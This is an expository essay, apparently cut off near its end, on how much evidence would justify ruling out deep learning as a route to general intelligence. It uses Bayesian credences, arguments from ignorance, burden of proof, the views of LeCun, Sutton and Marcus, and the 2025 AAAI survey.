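# Standards of evidence for ruling out deep learning as a route to general intelligence

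## What it would mean to rule out deep learning

Deep learning makes computer programs by training large networks of adjustable numbers on data. It produced most of the best-known AI systems of the 2020s. Researchers disagree about whether it can also lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do or learn the full range of human cognitive tasks. The heads of some leading AI companies expect AGI soon. But *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a 2025 survey thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it.

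Ruling out the view that deep learning can reach general intelligence means having evidence good enough to treat it as false and stop considering it. Suppose someone has read the experts who hold this view, cannot find a mistake in their reasoning, and knows of no theorem that contradicts them, but is still sure they are wrong. How much evidence she would need for that to be reasonable depends on what exactly she is sure of, because "deep learning won't get there" can mean many different things.

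### Networks, language models and scaling

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for words, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs other numbers. A network with many layers is called "deep". Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. A procedure called backpropagation then computes which direction of change in each parameter would reduce this error, and the program adjusts each parameter slightly in that direction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network gets good at the task. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes the finished models as "big, parametric curves" fitted to large datasets, and stresses that the parameters stay frozen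 once training ends.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a deep learning system that engineers first train to predict the next word of a text. The model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, which is feasible because the vocabulary is finite, as the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun explains in an interview in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). In later training, people rate the model's answers, or a computer checks them if they are programs or mathematical proofs, and the engineers adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

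Scaling means improving a system by using more computation, data or parameters while leaving the method largely unchanged. The classic argument for why this might achieve a lot is *The Bitter Lesson*, by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by trial and reward). Sutton (2019) drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods which exploit more computation end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. One of his examples is the chess program that used massive search to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Learning played little part in that program, so the essay is an argument for scalable methods in general, of which neural networks are only one.

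### What would count as general intelligence

Whether deep learning can be ruled out can depend on how general intelligence is defined. If "general" literally means able to solve every kind of problem, deep learning fails, but so does every other approach. LeCun makes this point in his interview with Manyika, citing the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, by which any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He says human intelligence is specialised too, since a $30 gadget can beat people at chess. In his view, people really use "AGI" to mean human-level AI, a system with all the capabilities of humans and perhaps better ones in some areas.

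That is close to the definition at the top of this section, but it leaves open whether a task like driving a car counts as cognitive. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that nobody has built a fully self-driving car, whereas any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). LLMs have further to go if skill in the physical world counts than if the test is desk work. Some people think AGI is already here, including OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who made that claim for the company's model GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed it in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), writing that success on a reasoning test is not proof of AGI and that he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

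Superintelligence sets a much higher bar, far above any human. A method could reach AGI and never get there.

### A grid of claims

Claims that deep learning won't lead to general intelligence differ in how much they exclude. The narrowest is that scaling up today's LLMs will not be enough. A broader one is that no deep learning system of any design will be enough alone. The broadest is that no general intelligence will contain any deep learning. Each claim entails the narrower ones, because scaled-up LLMs are a subset of deep learning systems, which are a subset of systems that contain some deep learning. A claim can't be more probable than something it entails, so a broader claim needs at least as much evidence as a narrower one, and in practice a good deal more.

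The claims also differ in strength. Someone may think success by 2040 is unlikely, that it definitely won't happen by then, or that it is impossible at any date. The table gives the kind of evidence each combination calls for.

| No general intelligence from... | Unlikely by 2040 | Definitely not by 2040 | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaled-up LLMs | Weaknesses that persist as the models grow | A missing ability, and grounds to think more computation will not supply it in time | A proof that holds for LLMs of any size |
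| deep learning alone | Similar weaknesses in the other designs that researchers have tried | Grounds that also cover designs nobody has invented yet | A proof that holds for every network that training could produce |
| any system with deep learning in it | Reasons to doubt hybrids as well, or a rival method far ahead | Grounds that cover every method someone might combine with deep learning | A proof that a trained part always spoils the whole |

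Waiting will settle the claims in the middle column, but it can never confirm the impossibility claims in the right-hand column, though a single working system would refute them. Establishing that something is impossible requires an argument that no system of the given kind could ever do it. A list of present systems' failures, however long, doesn't show that.

The claim in the bottom right-hand cell looks hopeless, because it could be true only if no machine of any kind can be generally intelligent. Any generally intelligent machine could be fitted with a small trained network that cleans up its camera images. It would then contain deep learning and still be generally intelligent.

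People often argue that LLMs are not enough, so AGI needs a new paradigm and must be far off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that AGI needs a new paradigm but disputes that this makes it far off. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has gone on for *t* years will go on for about *t* more. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, is nine years old, and modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, is sixteen. One way to write the rule is that the chance of waiting at least *s* more years for the next advance of that size is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance that it arrives sooner then reaches one quarter when *s* = *t*/3, which is three years for an advance as big as the transformer and a little over five for one as big as deep learning. This is a weak forecast because each estimate rests on a single interval.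 But anyone who argues that AGI won't arrive by 2040 because it needs a new paradigm has to explain why the next one will take so long.

### An example from 2023

*For the Record* (2023), posted anonymously on the internet forum LessWrong about six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, predicts that no deep learning system will be an artificial superintelligence. Its full title includes the prediction as a formula, DL ∩ ASI = ∅. The poster chose superintelligence because people disagree about what "AGI" means, and set the bar at feats like enclosing a star to harvest its energy or launching colony ships at nine-tenths of the speed of light. Fully self-driving cars "decidedly do not qualify". Somebody could therefore accept the prediction and still expect deep learning to reach human-level intelligence.

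The post's weak thesis is that deep learning, including architectures nobody has designed yet, will not be sufficient to create a superintelligence. As a rule of thumb, the poster counts a system as deep learning if it has millions or more randomly initialised parameters, arranged in largely uniform layers and updated by a simple algorithm like backpropagation. The strong thesis is that the first superintelligence will not use deep learning as a component. This would be false if the system used even a few trained layers to process images, but not if deep learning had only helped design its hardware.

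The strong thesis is only about the *first* superintelligence, so it is weaker than it looks. It could come true because some other method produced a superintelligence a year before deep learning would have. One commenter expected humans to build only AGIs, which would then build the superintelligences. If a deep learning AGI designed the first one with no trained networks in it, the strong thesis would also hold, even though deep learning had been the route.

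Another commenter made an equally sweeping claim in the opposite direction, that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning. But that commenter defined deep learning as the adjustment of large networks of interaction, "not necessarily backprop", which is so loose that almost nothing could disprove the claim. The original poster's definition is better because it leaves the poster's claim open to being disproved.

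### Credence and certainty

The post gives no numbers, and a commenter asked for them. The commenter gave the strong thesis a probability below 15% and said that someone at 50% would not be so far away, but that 95% "seems really wild to me".

These numbers are credences, or degrees of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayes' rule shows why the commenter reacted so differently to 50% and 95%. A credence of 15% is equivalent to odds of 15 to 85, and new evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from 15% to 50% requires evidence that is about 6 times more likely if the claim is true. Moving from 15% to 95% requires a factor of about 108, and moving from 15% to 99.99% requires a factor of more than 56,000.

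Certainty is a credence of exactly 0 or 1, or one so close that no ordinary evidence would change the person's mind. No evidence can raise a credence of exactly 0, because zero times anything is zero, so even a working AGI built with deep learning would make no difference. People who say they are sure seldom mean that, but they often mean that they have stopped considering the alternative. Being 90% confident that deep learning won't lead to general intelligence doesn't justify that. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told the news agency AFP that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030 "we'd put some time into planning for it".

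### Where three well-known critics stand

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, belongs in the top row. He told AFP in early 2025 that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him saying much the same at a talk in Paris in July 2026. He argues that a model can give a probability to every possible next word but not to every possible next frame of a video. His alternative, which is also deep learning, is a neural network that learns a simplified representation of the scene, leaving out the unpredictable detail, and a predictor, trained alongside it, that works on the representation. LeCun expects to need "a few conceptual breakthroughs", but says there is "no question" that machines will one day match humans in all domains.

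Even the narrow claim has an unclear boundary, though. LeCun and Manyika record him saying that a pure LLM does no search, and that systems that generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". If one of those systems became generally intelligent, whether he had been wrong would depend on how much can be added to an LLM before it stops being one.

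Sutton wants to repair deep learning, though he sounds more radical. In July 2026, when he left to start his own company, Oak Lab, he wrote that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and called for "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* includes the rest of his sentence, which says the methods need these changes before they can be a solid foundation for AI's more ambitious goals.

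In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton's main complaint is that an LLM's parameters never change once it is in use, so it cannot learn from its own experience. If engineers let them change, each new lesson tends to wipe out old ones. Sutton thinks this is "totally curable". Every parameter would get its own step size, so that most of them barely move when the program learns something new, and the program would keep adding new random units to the network as it runs. He calls the second part continual backprop and describes it as exactly like backpropagation apart from the new units. According to a lecture abstract from MIT CSAIL, his proposed architecture also uses learned weights throughout. His approach would probably count as deep learning by the rule of thumb in *For the Record*. In *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, 胡 (2026) reports that Sutton said that same month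 that AGI may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

Marcus has argued for years that deep learning must be combined with a system that manipulates explicit symbols, as algebra and ordinary computer code do. Such a hybrid includes deep learning, so he belongs in the middle row rather than the bottom one. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings while solving puzzles, but a believer in deep learning could claim the same result. If ordinary training led the network to build those models, deep learning produced them alone, but the result supports Marcus's view if OpenAI's engineers added separate symbolic machinery. Marcus himself complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, and says this leaves him less confident about what it can and can't do.

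He was firmer in November, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that present systems are not AGI, because if they were, the proof would not have needed a gifted human to guide it. The work also relied heavily on Lean, a symbolic proof checker, and he argued separately that the success may not carry over to other fields because they have nothing like it. Lean's role also shows why the word "alone" matters. If a trained network plus a proof checker ever amounted to general intelligence, the middle-row claim would be true, but most people would still say that deep learning had been the route.

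The bottom row is nearly empty. Even Case and Danger, who built a puzzle-solving program without neural networks, write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the field should not go back to purely symbolic AI. Their program did better in a contest after they combined it with a neural one. Anyone who is certain that deep learning cannot lead to general intelligence therefore needs their own argument, because LeCun, Sutton and Marcus do not express that certainty.

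## Why failing to disprove a claim does not show that it is false

A critic who has looked for a disproof of the experts' case for deep learning and found none may still have good reasons to be sure the experts are wrong, but the failed search isn't one of them. If it changes her mind at all, it should move her slightly towards their view.

### The argument from ignorance

An "argument from ignorance" is a fallacy that treats a lack of proof as proof of the opposite. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, describes two versions: concluding that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false, and concluding that it is false because nobody has proved it true. Both appear in disputes about deep learning. An enthusiast may reason that deep learning will produce general intelligence because nobody has shown it can't, and a sceptic that it won't because nobody has shown it can. The critic, however,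 has failed to prove the claim false and still believes it is false. Even the fallacy wouldn't support her belief, because applying it to her failure to disprove the claim would lead to the conclusion that the claim is true.

Reasoning from a lack of proof isn't always a mistake. In one of Walton's examples, the FBI investigates a man thoroughly and finds no evidence that he is a Soviet spy. The investigators can reasonably call his innocence plausible, but not certain, and stay open to further inquiry. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) contrasts Walton's view with that of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who insist that the argument is fallacious.

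Much of this dispute goes away if an argument can be strong or weak to some degree. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, use Bayes' rule to work out the degree. Their example is a drug that has shown no toxic effects in a test. Let *h* be the credence, before the test, that the drug is toxic. Let *n* be the chance that the test picks up a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, and *l* the chance that it comes back clean if the drug is harmless. After a clean test, the probability that the drug is harmless is

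*l*(1 − *h*) / (*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*)

Take *h* = 0.5 and *l* = 0.95. If a test that detects 90% of toxic drugs finds no toxic effects, the probability that the drug is harmless rises from 0.5 to about 0.9. If the test detects only 10% of them, the probability rises to 0.51. In both cases it is true that no toxic effects have been found. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has much the same form, and Hahn and Oaksford put it at the bottom of the scale because our tests for ghosts are insensitive and ghosts are improbable to begin with.

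The critic's search is also a test. Say she starts with a credence of 0.2 that deep learning can lead to general intelligence. If the claim is true, there is no valid disproof to find, so the search is certain to fail. If the claim is false, she might find a disproof, but it is hard to prove things about machines that nobody has built, so suppose the search still fails 80% of the time. Her credence after a failed search should be

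0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24

Her credence in the claim has gone up by only four percentage points, but no choice of numbers would make it go down, because the search is at least as likely to fail if the claim is true as if it is false. If a better search, one that missed only 10% of disproofs, also failed, her credence should rise to 0.71.

Supporters of deep learning should not read too much into this. Ten failed searches like hers would raise the credence from 0.2 to 0.70 if they were independent, but they probably aren't. If nobody has the mathematics to settle the question, all ten critics failed for the same reason, and the last nine failures add almost no evidence beyond the first.

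The critic can reply that her disbelief rests on other grounds and that she looked for a disproof only to be thorough. That is a fair reply, but those grounds then have to support all of her confidence. If she ends up nearly certain, they must have made her nearly certain before she started looking.

How much a failed search counts also depends on how complete the record is. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and hearing that "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". This is worthless if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has, it means Smith will be there. In their experiment, 72 Cardiff undergraduates took this kind of argument seriously in some settings. For example, they gave an average rating of 6.2 out of 10 to the inference that a book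 was on a library shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as absent. The literature on the limits of deep learning is more like the picnic with few replies, since most of the designs that a disproof would have to cover don't exist yet.

### When absence of evidence counts

A better sceptical argument is that researchers have worked on deep learning for years, and most people think they still haven't built a generally intelligent machine. The stock answer is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, said this when inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets.

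When somebody has looked for evidence of a claim and found none, that is usually evidence against the claim. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. If tracks are more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, then finding no tracks is evidence that no bear came. The inference fails if nobody went outside to check, or if a friend staying at the cabin might have covered up any tracks.

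Stephens notes that this shows only whether a credence should rise or fall. How far it should move depends on how likely the evidence was to have appeared by now if the claim is true. Suppose, as before, that the credence that deep learning can lead to general intelligence is 0.2, and that if it can, there was a 10% chance that it would have done so already. The lack of a generally intelligent machine then lowers the credence to about 0.18. If the chance was 90%, the credence falls to about 0.02.

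The argument is strong against people who expected general intelligence by now, but weak against people who always expected it to take longer. Sutton, for example, allows that it may take another 20 years, so its absence in 2026 is little evidence against his view. The argument will get stronger if more years pass without general intelligence, but it won't justify the critic's level of confidence unless a working method would almost certainly have succeeded by then.

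Sceptics sometimes also cite the lack of any theory showing that deep learning will lead to general intelligence, but this is weak evidence that it won't. Engineers mostly find out what a network can do by training it and looking at the results, so even if deep learning does lead to general intelligence, there is little reason to expect that anyone would have proved it in advance.

### What it takes to refute an existence claim

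"Some deep learning system could be generally intelligent" is an existential claim, a claim that at least one thing of a certain kind exists. The philosopher of science Karl Popper pointed out that one example is enough to prove such a claim, but no number of failures to find one can refute it, because an example might exist where nobody has looked. The reverse is true of universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove.

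A claim that something exists is easier to refute when it is narrower. Anyone can check whether there is a bear at the cabin by walking round it, or whether a model on sale today is generally intelligent by testing it on enough varied tasks. But refuting the claim that deep learning can lead to general intelligence would require ruling out every architecture, dataset and training method that anyone might ever try, at any size.

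People do sometimes refute a claim this broad. Physicists are about as sure that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine as they are of anything, and they didn't need to examine every design to become so sure. Popper observed that the law of conservation of energy can be stated as "there is no perpetual motion machine". A machine that did useful work for ever with no fuel would put out more energy than it took in, which would violate the law whatever the machine's design. A physicist can therefore reject a new design before finding the faulty part. The law deserves this much trust because physicists have tested it in a huge range of experiments, most of which have nothing to do with perpetual motion.

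To rule out deep learning in the same way, a critic needs to identify something that no trained network could do, whatever its size or design, and then show that general intelligence requires it. The second step is harder than it looks, because anything that humans can't do either can't be a requirement for general intelligence. Several critics have proposed arguments of this kind, and whether they succeed depends on their premises.

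### Cromwell's rule

Even if a critic has such a theory, the statistician Dennis Lindley would have advised her not to lower her credence to 0. He held that nobody should give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone can't settle. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* explains, appealed to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a one-in-a-million chance, because no evidence can change a credence of 0, not even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese.

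This is a weak rule. It forbids a credence of 0 but permits one in a billion, so a critic can obey it and still be practically certain. It also exempts logic and mathematics, so a critic can have a credence of 1 in a valid theorem. But that exemption does not extend to conclusions about machines that engineers build, because whether the theorem's definitions match those machines is not a question of logic.

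### When the argument itself might be wrong

Doubts like this matter most when the probabilities are tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were writing about catastrophes, such as the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, but their point applies to any claim that someone calls extremely unlikely. An expert who calculates that an event has a one-in-a-billion chance has worked out its probability on the assumption that the calculation is right. The overall probability of an event X is

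P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

where "sound" means that the expert's argument has no serious flaw, and the vertical bar means "given that". In one of their examples, an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the original figure.

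Now let X be the claim that deep learning can lead to general intelligence. Suppose the critic has an argument that puts its probability at 0.0001, and she is 95% sure that the argument is sound. If she found a hole in it, she would fall back to a credence of 0.2. That gives

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%, a hundred times what her argument seemed to establish. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the argument's conclusion stronger hardly helps. An argument that X is flatly impossible would still leave her at 1%. To get down to 0.0001 with the same fallback, even that argument would need no more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of being flawed.

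A 5% chance of a flaw seems low for an argument about the limits of machines. Ord and colleagues collected some error rates for scientific papers. One statistical estimate was that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. That is a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription. None of these rates is for arguments about the limits of machines, but those arguments usually need a premise about what intelligence is, which is much harder to check than arithmetic.

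Ord and colleagues calculate the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying the probability that its background theory is adequate, the probability that the model built on that theory is adequate, and the probability that the calculations are correct. If each is 98%, the argument has only a 94% chance of being sound. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed because its background theory was inadequate. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the way it conducts heat. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which generates additional heat, and checking his calculations would not have revealed it. Similarly, a computer can verify the calculations in a modern proof about neural networks by checking every line, but it can't verify that the proof models the right thing.

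A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York was safe rested partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural collisions. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in this argument: anyone making it must live on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. When they corrected for this, they still concluded that the risk was very small. The formula therefore needs a fallback credence for the case in which the argument fails, instead of treating the claim as proved.

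Having more than one argument can help a lot. If the critic has two independent arguments, each with a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. With a fallback of 0.2, that contributes 0.05% to her credence in X, down from 1% with a single argument. But the arguments have to be independent, because five arguments that assume the same theory of intelligence will all fail if the theory is wrong.

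The formula applies equally to people who are certain of success. An enthusiast whose argument makes X 99.99% likely, with the same 5% chance of a flaw and the same fallback, should lower that estimate to about 96%. The chance of failure is then about 4%, roughly 400 times what the argument implied.

These results depend mostly on the fallback of 0.2. With a fallback of 0.001, the critic's final probability would be about 0.00015, close to the one her argument gave. So she can justify near-certainty by defending a very low fallback, as long as her reasons for it are separate from the argument she has already counted. How low the fallback can reasonably go depends partly on how much weight the dissenting minority of experts deserves.

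### Teapots and the burden of proof

This can seem to permit believing anything. In 1952 Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could have disproved it, and Russell thought it would be nonsense to demand that anyone try. There are too many such claims for anyone to have time to keep an open mind about them all.

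*Arguing from Ignorance* (Adler, 1997) begins with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a lone juror holds out against a murder conviction by asking what would happen if the others were wrong. Another juror replies that the building might fall on his head, and that "You can suppose anything." Adler sympathises with the second juror. He distinguishes a bare possibility, which anyone can make consistent with the evidence by adding enough assumptions, from a serious possibility, which deserves an open mind. Stories of alien abduction are possible in the bare sense, but the aliens would have to travel at close to the speed of light or faster, extensive searches have found no life beyond the Earth, and psychology offers credible explanations of the reports. Adler argues that if bare possibility were a good enough reason not to reject a claim, we could never reject anything.

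The fact that nobody has disproved deep learning as a route to general intelligence is very little evidence for it, so its supporters need positive reasons. They have some, which makes their claim different from Russell's example of a teapot orbiting the sun. Nobody can explain how a teapot could have got into that orbit, Russell made it too small for any observation to count against it, and an orbiting saucer would be just as well supported. Deep learning is a method that people can run. It has produced abilities that nobody knew how to program by hand, its supporters can make predictions that could turn out wrong, and some of the people who know it best have given reasons for thinking it will go further. Those reasons may be bad, but somebody has to show that they are, and pointing out that teapots are also hard to disprove doesn't show it. Deep learning also wouldn't have to break any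 well-tested law, as visitors from other stars would.

In the formula, the difference is in the fallback. Even without any argument against it, the teapot is extremely improbable, because there was never any reason to expect one. A 5% chance that the arguments are flawed, multiplied by a fallback of one in a billion, is negligible. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about whether their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for it to do so, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world.

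Adler also borrows an ancient challenge to believe that the number of stars is even. He says that nobody has disproved this, yet you can't believe it because you know you lack adequate evidence. A credence of about 0.5 seems right. Nobody has disproved that the number is exactly some randomly chosen twenty-digit number, either, but that claim deserves a credence of practically zero. Being undisproved is compatible with almost any credence, so the credence has to be based on something else. The example also shows that someone who finds the case for deep learning unconvincing can decline to believe that it is a route to general intelligence without believing that it isn't.

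People often defend the stronger position by saying that the burden of proof is on the other side. Walton defines a burden of proof as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Courts allocate it in advance. If the prosecution fails to prove guilt, the verdict is "not guilty", and nobody has to be certain that the defendant is innocent. In another of his examples, a customer says that a dry cleaner has lost her dress, but she has lost the receipt and the shop has no record of the dress. The judge rules for the shop without requiring it to prove that she never brought the dress in.

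In research, the usual convention is that people should support what they assert. Anyone who claims that deep learning will produce general intelligence takes on a burden of proof, and so does anyone who claims that it certainly won't. Walton cites the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who warned against taking on such a burden unnecessarily and compared arguers who do so to an army that could easily have defended its fort but marched out and lost in the open field. A sceptic who says only that she hasn't been convinced doesn't need evidence that deep learning will fail, but a critic who is sure it will fail does.

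### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence someone needs for a conclusion depends on how they plan to use it. Walton remarks that if a man picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded, it may make sense for him to handle it as if it were. He has no evidence that it is loaded, but mistaking a loaded gun for an empty one is far worse than the reverse.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had insisted on being, before they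 set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

The best-known reply is that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that they should assign probabilities and leave the decisions to whoever has to act. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so nobody can say how bad it would be to accept it wrongly without knowing what the vaccine is for. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that a scientist who announces that the probability is 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.9, which also requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough.

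Whoever is right about science in general, the disagreement makes little difference here. Jeffrey's view is the better guide to the critic's credence. If the formula gives her 1%, her credence is 1% whether the stakes are high or low. But ruling a claim out also means that she stops considering it, which is an action whose consequences depend on whether the claim is true. If continuing to consider the claim takes effort *c*, and ignoring it when it is true causes a loss *L*, she should stop only when her credence is below *c*/*L*. Jeffrey gives an example in which knowledge is worth so much more than the effort of looking for it that inquiry is rational even with a 0.001 chance of success.

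If *L* can be as large as anyone likes, this rule requires us to pay attention to any sufficiently frightening story, however improbable. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends giving weight to small chances of enormous harm, answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer wouldn't help somebody worried about the teapot, but it does apply to a credence of 1%. At 1%, the critic can reasonably ignore deep learning only if being wrong would be less than a hundred times as bad for her as continuing to think about it. That may well be true of a graduate student choosing a research topic, who has better uses for her time, but it is very unlikely to be true of a government deciding whether to pay a few people to plan for the arrival of general intelligence.

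## The 2025 AAAI survey and the weight of a dissenting minority

If a critic's argument against deep learning turns out to be flawed, she has to rely on her other evidence, which for most people is mainly expert opinion. Sceptics usually quote a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, in which 76% of survey respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This is a good reason to doubt that scaling will be enough, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt deep learning as a whole, and it doesn't come close to justifying certainty.

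### Who answered the survey

Francesca Rossi, then the association's president, had recruited 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the state of the field. She also wanted to hear from the wider community, and 475 people filled in a questionnaire. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

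The questionnaire covered 17 topics, and people could skip the ones that didn't interest them. Just over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and only 31% answered those about robots and other AI systems with bodies. The 76% may therefore come from fewer than 475 people. If only 31% answered the AGI questions, it would come from about 147 people, and the margin of sampling error would be 7 percentage points instead of 4. A bigger worry is that the respondents all volunteered and may not think like the researchers who ignored the survey.

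Two other results bear on the broader claim that deep learning alone won't be enough. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, the kind Marcus wants to add. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI.

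The 84% is odd because it should be no larger than the 76%. If current approaches are all neural networks, anyone who thinks neural networks alone can't produce general intelligence should also doubt that scaling up current approaches will. Some respondents may have counted hybrids as current approaches, since Google DeepMind had already combined a neural network with symbolic methods in its geometry program AlphaGeometry. Or different people may have answered the two questions. Either way, a difference of a few points between such results doesn't mean much.

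### What the 76% leaves open

"Unlikely" covers a wide range of probabilities. In its reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "unlikely" as anything up to 33% and "very unlikely" as anything up to 10%. Someone who gave scaling a one-in-five chance of success could reasonably have ticked "unlikely". Live Science nonetheless ran the headline *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, which presents doubt about scaling as agreement that it cannot work.

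The question was also about scaling, which people can reject without rejecting deep learning. LeCun would presumably be among the 76%, yet he wants to replace LLMs with another kind of neural network. Sutton wants to repair the training method. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Sutton calls adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "probably a mistake", and LeCun has called combining neural networks with symbolic AI "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Marcus thinks this hybrid approach is winning. All three agree that scaling isn't enough but disagree about almost everything that follows from it, so the survey result can't be used to count how many people doubt deep learning.

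The other 24% are hard to interpret too, because some of those who didn't call scaling unlikely to work may have been neutral or unsure. The share of experts who think deep learning can lead to AGI could therefore be smaller than 24%. It could also be much larger, because it includes people like LeCun, who doubt scaling but not deep learning. The calculations below use 24% because there is no better figure. A questionnaire also reveals little about people's reasons. The interviews Carla Zoe Cremer published in 2021 are more useful for that.

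### A 95% forecast that seems to contradict the survey

Barnett (2020) asked a different question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts: *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In November 2025, the combined forecast of 274 people was 95%.

It looks as if one of the two groups must be badly wrong, but a single person could consistently give both answers. Suppose she thinks there is a 15% chance that scaling up current approaches will produce the first AGI this century, a 45% chance that deep learning with some new ideas will, a 3% chance that a completely different method will, and a 37% chance that nobody will build AGI at all. She would tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to work. On Metaculus she would consider only the cases in which somebody builds AGI, and answer

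(15 + 45) / (15 + 45 + 3) ≈ 95%

She could even think AGI probably won't happen. If she gave a 19% chance to AGI from deep learning, 1% to AGI from anything else and 80% to no AGI, her answer would still be 95%. So the Metaculus forecast is evidence about deep learning's rivals, not evidence that deep learning will succeed. Metaculus users think the rivals have very little chance of producing AGI first. They gave human brain simulation, once a popular candidate, a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

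Even that evidence is modest. The question stays open until the end of 2099, so wrong forecasts won't be exposed soon, and people who forecast AI in their free time may be more enthusiastic about it than most. "Based on" could also cover a hybrid with a neural network at its core.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) what a novice should do when two experts disagree and she can't follow the technical argument. He thought she could look at how well each expert answers the other's objections, how many other experts agree with each, and each one's credentials, conflicts of interest, and track record.

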